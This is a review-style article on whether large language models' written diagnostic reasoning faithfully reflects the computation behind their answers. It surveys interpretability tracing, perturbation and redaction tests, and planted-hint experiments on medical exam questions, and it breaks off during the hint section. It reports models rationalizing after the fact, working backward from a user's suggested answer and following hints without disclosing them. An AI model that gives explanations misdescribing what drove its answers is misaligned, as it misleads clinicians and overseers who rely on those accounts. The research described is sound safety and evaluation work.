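# When an AI model's stated diagnostic reasoning differs from the computation behind its answer

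## What it means for a diagnostic explanation to be faithful

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will usually name a likely disease when given a description of a patient and write out reasons for it. That explanation is *faithful* if it correctly identifies the factors that caused the answer and how they affected it. An explanation can be unfaithful even when the diagnosis is right and the medical claims are sound, so the problem is hard to spot by reading.

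### How a model comes to write its reasons

A model processes all the text so far and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The model produces both the diagnosis and the sentence justifying it this way. Ordinary training favors text that resembles human writing or that graders rate highly, but it does not check whether a sentence such as "I took his age into account" accurately describes the calculation.

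Many models write a *chain of thought*, meaning step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the process in two steps. The model *M* receives the case *x* and generates reasoning *c*. It then generates the answer *y* from the case and the reasoning together:

*c* ~ *M*(· | *x*), then *y* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *c*)

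The sign ~ means "drawn from the probabilities that the model assigns". The case *x* appears in both steps, so a patient's details can affect the answer through the written reasoning or directly, through calculation that isn't written out. Only experiments can show how much each route affects the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an arithmetic example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation resembled a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60"), and other parts did more conventional addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, but the description leaves out the lookup. Barez and colleagues suspect that such gaps will persist because these models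 are designed to run many calculations side by side, and a sentence can describe only one of them. They concede that most of the evidence comes from smaller models.

The gap between a model's stated reasoning and its computation is sometimes visible in the text. In a counting test, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong number, and in 434 of them the number did not follow from the reasoning shown.

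### Three texts that people call "the model's reasoning"

The *reasoning trace* is the full chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, that a reasoning model writes before it replies. The *visible response* is the answer and explanation that the user sees. An *explanation requested afterwards* is new text that the model generates after it has answered, in reply to a question like "why did you say that?"

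The trace and the response can differ a good deal. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps in both by the kind of thinking they displayed. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in traces and 5.4% in final outputs. The study was not about medicine, but diagnosis consists largely of weighing one disease against another, and a short response may leave that out. The response can also omit an influence that appears in the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined cases where one of 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint planted in the question. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the response.

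Users of commercial models often cannot make this comparison. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers receive a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2, no reasoning text. A hospital that files the reasoning it receives with a patient's record may therefore be filing a paraphrase.

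An explanation requested after the answer cannot have caused it, but it can still describe the causes correctly. A test of faithfulness should therefore check whether the facts the explanation cites affected the answer. Often they did not. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed models' answers by inserting lines into their reasoning traces. When asked to explain those answers, the models mostly gave reasons other than the inserted lines.

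### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Accuracy means that a model's answer is correct, and *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only in this sense. Plausibility and faithfulness are properties of the explanation, and the usual distinction between them comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, define plausibility as coherence with human reasoning and understanding, and they attribute models' skill at producing plausible explanations to training on a broad range of human language. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario".

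A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but faithfulness has to be tested indirectly because nobody can directly observe the model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model.

Three more terms describe particular ways an explanation can fall short of being faithful. An *incomplete* explanation leaves out a factor that affected the answer. *Decorative* reasoning has no causal effect on the answer. *Post-hoc rationalization* is reasoning composed to fit a conclusion the model had already reached another way.

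Related research uses some of these terms differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that studies of invented facts use "faithful" for output that stays true to the user's input. In that sense, a model is unfaithful if it reports high cholesterol when the notes record it as normal, which is a different fault from misdescribing its own reasoning. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) would have clinicians score how "complete" a response is by whether it contains the steps needed to support a defensible conclusion. A response could get full marks and still omit the fact that decided the model's answer. The three authors call what they score "expressed clinical reasoning" and do not treat a score as evidence of the model's internal process.

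### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more exactly. They require an explanation to give a correct "causal abstraction" of the computation, meaning a simplified account that keeps the causally important parts. They divide this requirement into four conditions.

*Causal relevance* applies to individual steps in the reasoning. If replacing a statement with its opposite doesn't change the model's answer, the statement is causally irrelevant.

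*Causal dependence* is about whether the reasoning as a whole produces the conclusion. Every step may be correct even though the conclusion comes from somewhere else. Their example is a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. Someone adds a line to the question that falsely gives the sum as 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step and conclude "32 cm" without mentioning the added line, in which case the geometry it shows is not the reason for its answer.

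An explanation is *complete* if it states every critical cause of the model's answer. It does not need to record every internal operation, because a list of billions of numbers would not help readers.

*Soundness* requires the reasoning to meet the standards of good reasoning in its field, such as logic or, for a diagnosis, medicine. Unlike relevance, dependence and completeness, which compare the text with the computation, soundness compares the text with an outside norm, so a clinician can assess it without access to the model. If a model rules out a heart attack because the patient is a woman, and writes exactly that, its reasoning is unsound but its report is faithful. The report is still valuable because a doctor who reads it can see the error.

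Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent about soundness. They call it "not a strict requirement", since a model can reason incorrectly, but then describe all four conditions, including soundness, as "jointly necessary". In practice, their summary definition doesn't require it. Under that definition, a faithful explanation names every factor that causally affected the decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together to produce it. An earlier version, which they released in July 2025, also required procedural correctness. The newer wording is better, because under the old one an honest account of a mistake would have counted as unfaithful.

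### One patient, four explanations

The following invented case is based on a figure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), in which a model gives different answers for two patients who differ only in age.

A man of 45 has chest pain that comes on at rest and not with effort. His blood pressure and cholesterol are normal. A model asked whether he has heart disease answers that he probably does not. When researchers change only his age, to 65, the answer becomes yes. It also becomes yes when they restore his age and make the pain come on with effort. Changing his blood pressure or cholesterol makes no difference. His age and the kind of pain therefore decided the original answer.

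| Explanation | What the model writes | How it relates to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Probably not heart disease, because he is 45 and the pain comes on at rest. At 65, or with pain on effort, I would have answered yes." | Names both deciding facts and the direction in which each one worked |
| Incomplete | "Probably not heart disease, because the pain comes on at rest." | Correct about the pain, silent about his age |
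| Decorative | "High blood pressure and cholesterol damage the arteries of the heart. His are normal. Probably not heart disease." | True statements, but the answer stays the same if someone deletes them or reverses them |
| Misleading | "His normal blood pressure and cholesterol settled it. His age made no difference." | Credits facts that had no effect and denies one that did |

All four would pass as plausible, and all four come with the same answer. Only the experiment with the altered patients separates them.

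Researchers disagree about whether the incomplete explanation is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any account in ordinary language must compress the model's computation, and that treating every omission as unfaithfulness confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues also allow for compression, so the two groups disagree only about which factors are too important to leave out. Age reverses the answer here, so an explanation that omits it is unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' definition. Distinguishing incomplete from misleading explanations is still useful, because adding a line about age would fix the incomplete one, while the misleading one must be discarded. Without that line, a doctor who relies on "the pain comes on at rest" will wrongly expect the model to answer no for the next 65-year-old man with the same pain.

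Decorative reasoning can still be correct and useful. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a small model that wrote out six steps of logical deduction while its commitment to its answer, measured by a proxy read from its intermediate calculations, did not change at all. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it from textbook knowledge. A doctor can check that explanation against the patient and may find it helpful, but cannot treat it as a record of how the model reached the diagnosis.

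### Why the mismatch matters in medicine

A reader who sees a right answer with a convincing explanation will tend to trust how the model reached it, but that method may fail on the next patient if the pattern changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compares the model to a medical student who has memorized that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in multiple-choice exams but fails when a case depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. The risk is not remote. When Bolla and colleagues took the clinical concepts that six models had cited and removed them from the exam questions one at a time, only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Evaluations of clinical reasoning seldom test for faithfulness, which *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls "the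 clearest gap" among the qualities it reviews.

Medical researchers have often assumed that a model's written reasoning accurately describes its computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 preprints from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort them by how much they relied on that assumption. In 217 of them (21.7%), a method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%). A typical case is a system that diagnoses its own errors by reading the chain of thought.

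The overall figure may be somewhat high, because a hand check of 100 papers found that GPT-4o tended to overrate those that merely used chain of thought as a component. Barez and colleagues added further automated and manual checks for the medical group. That group has only 35 papers, so sampling error would allow a true share from about a quarter to somewhat over half. Even at the low end, a good deal of published medical work depends on the stated reasoning being faithful, which its authors could not establish by reading it.

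Doctors' explanations can also be unfaithful. A physician may recognize a disease within seconds and then cite findings that did not prompt the diagnosis. Psychologists have known since at least Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 work that people often give convincing but inaccurate accounts of their own decisions.

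## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Researchers have two main ways of testing whether a chain of thought affects the answer. Some look for the cause of an answer in the model's internal calculations. Others use *perturbation tests*, in which they change the case or the written reasoning and check whether the answer and the explanation change.

### Tracing a diagnosis inside a model

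Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a simple diagnostic problem. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a *replacement model* that approximately reproduces the original's internal activity using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as a symptom or a disease. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

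For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next word. The result is an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are features and whose lines are causal contributions. They drop the nodes and lines that contribute little, and manually group features with related meanings. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

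The medical prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The question is which one other symptom to ask about, and the model answers "visual disturbances". These findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure, but the word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt.

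In the graph, features for the patient's condition and symptoms activate features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure. The model also activates features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. The preeclampsia features then activate features for other signs of the disease, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that if the model had merely matched words, the lines would run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances".

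When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off too. The model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that an unwritten diagnosis produced the original answer.

After giving that answer, the model wrote that the presentation strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a red flag for severe disease. This rationale came too late to affect the answer, but it includes the diagnosis that the experiment identified as the answer's cause. It does not mention how much the pregnancy influenced the answer.

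Another of the team's cases, a 45-year-old man with a month of fatigue and breathlessness and ankles that swell by evening, is less reassuring. The model suggests asking about chest pain and writes a rationale about heart failure and acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). In the graph, the features for acute coronary syndrome receive only weak input from the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other, as a reader of its rationale would assume.

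The same study includes the sum of 36 and 59, for which the model claimed to have carried the one. One part of the calculation estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. The researchers found that the model used this two-part method even in the conversation where it gave its account. According to them, a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

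Reasoning written before an answer can also misdescribe how the model reached it. In one prompt, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph shows that the model worked backward from 4 to choose 0.8 as the cosine, then presented 0.8 as a step toward the answer. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the written calculation changed to match. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, the suggested answer did not change its result.

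These graphs are the most direct evidence on individual answers, but there are few of them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes, including the preeclampsia case, which has textbook symptoms. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* concludes that such a graph can justify "local" trust, for one type of diagnosis in one type of case.

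Later work on medical text covers more models in less detail. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, as they processed 8,617 hospital discharge summaries. Professional coders had already assigned each summary a diagnosis code, and the researchers sorted the codes into 17 broad categories, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. In every model, they found single features that distinguished one category from the rest. They scored each feature by AUC, the chance that it is more active on a summary from its own category than on one from another category. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best features scored 0.80 to 0.92 in one family of models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the other.

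A model can represent a concept internally without the concept affecting what it writes. To test for an effect, Vaidyanathan and colleagues strengthened the internal signal for a disease category, and they report that this changed the models' answers. In one model family, it produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. But categories such as circulatory disease are too broad to identify which finding led a model to a particular diagnosis.

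*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a concept is present in the model but does not affect its answer. Two models that interpret medical images missed nearly every pneumothorax (collapsed lung), yet a simple statistical classifier trained on their internal activity could detect the condition with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75. Finding a disease concept inside a model is therefore not enough to explain its diagnosis. Researchers also have to change the concept and see whether the diagnosis changes.

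### Answers that form before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for post-hoc rationalization in five small models by testing whether a model had already settled on its answer when it began writing its reasoning. The models chose between two answers to non-medical questions about sport, anachronisms, social norms or logical deduction.

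The researchers tried to predict each final answer from the model's internal activity just before the reasoning began. They could do this almost perfectly on anachronisms and social norms (AUCs of at least 0.988), but less reliably on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88). Writing out the reasoning also tended to help most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4% to 89.6%. These models seem to work out an answer while writing when the problem requires it, and otherwise often have one before they start.

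*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that a model has not necessarily decided on an answer just because researchers can decode it early. The paper also cites conflicting results from 2026. One group could decode answers to easy exam questions early, while another could decode precise answers only a step or two before the end.

Cox and colleagues partly answered this objection. While a model was writing, they pushed its internal activity toward the opposite answer. The answer often flipped, and more often than after an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Models sometimes changed their reasoning to suit the new answer. One wrote, for example, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. The medical equivalent of the Messi error would be citing a finding that the patient does not have, which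 a doctor could catch only by checking the explanation against the patient.

When the team replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Reasoning that argued for the wrong answer had a greater effect, changing more than half of every model's answers on the anachronisms task. So a model may not need its own reasoning but may still follow bad reasoning it is given, and deleting the reasoning can give a different test result from falsifying it.

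### Editing the case and the reasoning

Perturbation tests of chain of thought owe much to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, reworded it and inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stayed the same, it probably did not depend on the text. They found cases in which larger models ignored their own reasoning. Cox and colleagues point out that this may be the better behavior. If a model already has the right answer, ignoring an inserted mistake is better for the user than following it, even though ignoring it counts as unfaithful.

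In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted these tests to medicine. They tested 14 models: nine general or medical open-weight models, two open-weight models trained to reason at length, and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5). The models gave about 364,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from four medical benchmarks.

The team devised 30 edits. Seventeen alter the written reasoning, for example by cutting it off partway, deleting a step or swapping two steps, and the model continues from the altered text. The other 13 alter the question, and the model starts over. These edits may remove a sentence, change the patient's age or sex, add an irrelevant fact, negate a finding, reverse the severity of a condition or change a time phrase.

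In one question, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" and asked again, the model still discussed acute mountain sickness in its new reasoning and chose acetazolamide again.

To see how common this was, the team examined the edits that changed age, sex or severity, or that negated a finding. For each one, they recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The results cover 10,615 edited questions but only the 11 open-weight models, because the team had not stored the commercial models' reasoning.

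| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the *Chain-Decoupling Rate* and use it as their main measure of faithfulness. The figure does not depend much on how they detected a mention. They got 72.9% by searching for the new words and 74.3% by having a language model judge whether the reasoning used the edit. Rates for individual models ranged from 25.6% to 95.9%. BioMistral-7B had the highest rate, but it was one of two models whose reasoning averaged only about 21 words, which left little room to mention anything.

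Two board-certified clinicians then reviewed 197 of the edited questions. For 98.5% of them, neither clinician thought the edit had clearly made a different answer correct. So in most cases the model was right to keep its answer. Xu and colleagues accept this but argue that faithful reasoning should still reflect the new detail.

That argument is weaker than it looks because the decoupling rate counts harmless omissions as failures. If changing a patient's sex makes no difference to a model's answer, the explanation can leave out the patient's sex and still be faithful. The mountain sickness example is a real failure because the reasoning repeats a word that is no longer in the question. But the example does not show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer, because the model may have misread the question, reasoned about the acute illness and taken its answer from that reasoning.

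The cases in which the answer changed are better evidence of unfaithfulness. They make up 19.5% of the total, and the reasoning mentioned the edit that altered the answer in only about 15% of them (2.9 out of 19.5). The share stays at about 15% without Meditron-7B, a weak medical model whose answers changed after most edits. In the other 85%, some answers may have changed because of the wording rather than the medical content, but the explanations didn't mention that either.

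The clinicians also assessed 75 altered answers for harm, and both judged 10 of them (13.3%) harmful. In one, a patient with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became a non-urgent case after a demographic edit.

Xu and colleagues ran two further, more direct tests of whether the reasoning causes the answer. In one, they corrupted the reasoning and measured the change in accuracy. The median change across all 14 models was about zero, and for 11 of them accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

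This null result is less decisive than it sounds, because many of the edits were mild. The paper's main text describes one edit as replacing "a decisive token", but according to the appendix it shifts a randomly chosen number by between −3 and +7, and the published rule would also match the number in a label such as "Step 2". Another edit inserts a remark such as "recall that the order of operations applies here". When the researchers cut the reasoning in half, the model still had the whole question and could rewrite the missing half. No edit introduced an argument for a different answer, although such arguments were very effective in Cox and colleagues' anachronism task. Accuracy is also a blunt measure, because it stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

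In the other test, nine open-weight models answered with and without a chain of thought. Writing one changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 points, so a typical model did about as well without it. But accuracy fell by 12.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B when they reasoned first, so the reasoning, or the instruction to produce it, must have changed many of these two models' answers, mostly for the worse.

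Xu and colleagues call "decorative" "weaker than unfaithful", because an unfaithful explanation must also misdescribe what caused the answer. In the preeclampsia case, for example, the rationale had no effect on the answer but correctly described its main cause.

The tests make it likely that much of the reasoning these open-weight models write for exam questions does not produce their answers. They are weaker evidence about the models that people now use. Most of the open-weight models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. For the commercial models, there is no decoupling rate and no comparison with direct answers. Their answers changed after only 5% to 10% of the edits that Xu and colleagues meant to be clinically important, but given the clinicians' verdict on the edited questions, keeping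 the same answer could have been good judgment.

### Removing evidence from the case

Afolabi and colleagues tested more capable models: ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each answered 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word REDACTED and asked the question again. They call the average share of redactions that changed the answer *causal density*:

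Causal density = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [(1/*T*ᵢ) Σₜ **1**(*ŷ*ᵢ,ₜ ≠ *ŷ*ᵢ)]

*N* is the number of questions, and *T*ᵢ is the number of reasoning steps for question *i*. The model's original answer is *ŷ*ᵢ, and *ŷ*ᵢ,ₜ is its answer after the redaction for step *t*. **1**(…) equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. A question with five steps scores 0.2 if one redaction changes the answer. Causal density is the average score across the *N* questions.

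The result was 0.10 for ChatGPT-5, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.12 for Claude. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that reasoning steps often do not drive the models' predictions. However, their procedure removes evidence from the question rather than altering the reasoning, so it tests whether the model needed each finding it cited.

The researchers' example shows why a model might keep its answer after they redact a finding it cited. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles full of microbes. The first answer option, Chediak-Higashi syndrome, is a rare inherited disorder that fits all of these findings. The researchers redact "recurrent bacterial infections", but his repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections are still in the next sentence, and the silver hair and abnormal cells remain. A good doctor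 would make the same diagnosis from what is left, and would still have been right to cite the infections.

Clinical vignettes are often redundant in this way, because several findings point to the same disease. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever at least two of four signs are present, and a patient has all four. Removing any one sign leaves three, so the diagnosis never changes and causal density is zero. Yet the diagnosis depends entirely on these signs, so an explanation that listed all four would be faithful. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single redactions give only a lower bound on causal influence, and they recommend removing several steps together. A useful control would be to remove an equal number of findings the model did not cite. If the cited findings mattered, removing them should change more answers than removing the uncited ones.

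They also report that removing cited text corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and they treat this as a sign of unfaithfulness. When ChatGPT-5 had first answered wrongly, 31% of redactions led it to the right answer (the *rescue rate*). When it had first answered correctly, 5% led it to a wrong one (the *damage rate*). But the rescue rate is based on only 8 questions for ChatGPT-5, 11 for Gemini and 14 for Claude. ChatGPT-5 got the other 92 questions right, so redaction spoiled more of its answers (5% of 92, or about 4.6) than it corrected (31% of 8, or about 2.5).

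The redactions also did more harm than good for the other two models. Accuracy fell by 2 points for ChatGPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. For Claude, the paper reports a fall of 1 point in its text and 8 in a table, and the damage and rescue rates are consistent with 8. A few rescues would be expected anyway, since a model that abandons a wrong answer will sometimes reach the right one.

Redundancy also makes it harder to interpret Bolla and colleagues' finding that removing a cited concept seldom changed the answer. Removals changed the answer 21.2% of the time when the model had answered correctly and 39.8% of the time when it had answered incorrectly. Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts, which they then rationalize. Overlapping evidence could also explain the difference. Easy questions probably contain more of it,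 so models would tend to get them right and removing one finding would seldom matter. Consistent with this, removals changed fewer answers on the easy questions than on the hard ones.

Random variation is another possible cause. Bolla and colleagues put each question to each model ten times, at a setting that lets answers vary between runs. Removals tended to have the most effect on the questions where a model's answers varied most. For MedGemma, a medical model, 90% of removals changed the answer among the questions it answered least consistently. An unstable answer will often change after a removal whether or not the removed concept mattered, and the change will be counted as an effect of the concept. Afolabi and colleagues ran the models at default settings, so their figures could include some of the same noise.

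In a result that does not depend on removals, Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on the answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Across repeated runs of a single model, the average overlap in cited concepts was between 3% and 14%. Different wordings for the same finding may explain part of the low overlap. Even so, a single list of cited concepts is probably an incomplete account.

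Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of redundant evidence by changing the answer options and leaving the patient's details as they were. According to Afolabi and colleagues, the study replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A model that reasoned from the findings should have rejected the remaining options and chosen the new one, but accuracy fell substantially in every model. Afolabi and colleagues take this as evidence of pattern matching. That is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder, because the model has to rule out every disease listed instead of only finding the best fit. The experiment tested how models choose answers and did not test their written explanations, so it gives only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

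### When a model can answer without writing

A chain of thought reveals more about how a model reached its answer when the model could not have answered without it. If the model can produce the answer immediately, the written reasoning may not affect it. If the problem is too hard for that, the model has to store intermediate results in the text and use them later, so at least part of the text must affect the answer. The contrast between logical deduction and anachronisms in Cox and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern.

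Even a small model from 2024 could take some reasoning steps without writing them down. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". Preeclampsia was also an unwritten intermediate step.

In the broadest medical comparison, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text in nine languages, asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning. Asking for reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%). Stronger models lost less. Among the best performers, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped by 1.6 points and GPT-4o by 3.5.

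Many of these tasks involve extracting or classifying information in a patient's notes, which may require careful reading more than long deduction, so the results may not apply to difficult diagnoses. The comparison is also uncertain for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which lost 2.1 points. It normally writes a reasoning trace before any reply, so it may still have reasoned when asked for the answer alone.

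None of these studies covers the frontier models of late 2026, and it is still unclear how much diagnosis those models can do without writing out their reasoning. As models improve, they will answer more routine cases immediately, and any reasoning they write for those cases is more likely to play no part in producing the answer. They will also become able to solve harder cases, some of which may still require written reasoning. Where a provider allows it, a hospital could test a model by running its own cases with reasoning switched off. If the diagnoses stay the same, the chain of thought is weak evidence of how the model reached them.

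## Whether models mention what swayed them

When researchers plant an influence themselves, they know what a faithful explanation would have to mention. This removes much of the guesswork left by deleting a finding or editing a chain of thought, since those methods don't show what else might have produced the answer.

### The planted-hint test

Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer. They ask again with a hint that favors a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. They then check whether the explanation mentions the hint. The *disclosure* rate is the share of explanations that do:

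Disclosure rate = (switched answers whose explanation mentions the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

Studies should exclude answers that did not change when the hint was added, because an explanation can leave out a hint that had no effect and still be faithful. Some answers also change by chance, so a careful study measures how often answers change without a hint.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). In one version, the prompt contained a series of solved questions in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, and their explanations supported that answer without mentioning the pattern.

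*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention hints more often than other models do. Later that year, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) showed that reasoning models' disclosure rates were still low, often below 20%.

### Hints in medical exam questions

Afolabi and colleagues ran two such experiments on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same 100 MedQA questions they used for redaction. In the first, which resembled Turpin's, the models saw three solved questions with the correct answer always at position B, followed by a question with the correct answer in a different position. They wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned position, but the error was so rare that there was almost nothing to disclose.

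Gemini may be an exception, though not in the direction the researchers expected. After seeing three solved questions with the answer at B, it got 97% of questions right when the correct answer was elsewhere and 80% when it was at B again. This would be consistent with Gemini avoiding B a fourth time in a row. If so, position influenced its answers, and its explanations left that out.

In the second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the hinted option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%, 26% and 13% respectively. Using an automatic search, the researchers found no mention of the wrong hints in ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations, but found mentions in 51% of Claude's. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether it mentioned it or not, so mentioning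 the hint could alert a reader but did not make the answer more reliable.

The search probably missed some mentions, because it looked for phrases containing the word "hint" and would not have counted a phrase like "as you suggested". ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a hidden reasoning trace by default, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 does so only if a developer switches it on. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini may therefore have been summaries of longer reasoning that mentioned the hint.

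Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested a wider range of hints on 1,804 medical questions. The seven types included a user's opinion, a highlighted option, a supposed clinical guideline, and a reminder that the model had given a certain answer before. Each type had two versions that favored different options. Seven models produced over 189,000 answers, and another language model judged whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint.

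Disclosure varied greatly by model and type of hint. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, acknowledged hints up to 84% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% for GPT-4o. Average disclosure was highest for hints presented as guidelines and below 10% for hints built into the structure of the prompt and for reminders of an earlier answer. The reminders rarely changed an answer, so their low figure comes from relatively few cases.

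The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the published formula divides by all the questions instead of only those where the answer changed. Under that formula, a model could score 84% only by following at least 84% of the hints, yet Ji and colleagues report that QwQ-32B resisted hints better than average. They presumably divided by the number of changed answers, which would be the right measure.

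### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

A patient's record seldom contains a line that names the correct option, but it may well contain a mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis that doctors copy from note to note until it looks like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared these two kinds of influence on the same 8,627 questions.

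The *fabricated evidence* is a false clinical claim that supports a particular wrong option. One example is the claim that revised guidelines have cut the required length of a manic episode to five days, which would make bipolar I disorder the best fit. The matching *bare assertion* is only that, according to the guideline, the correct answer is B. Each question also had one version with no hint and two with true hints. Three models gave a total of 129,405 answers.

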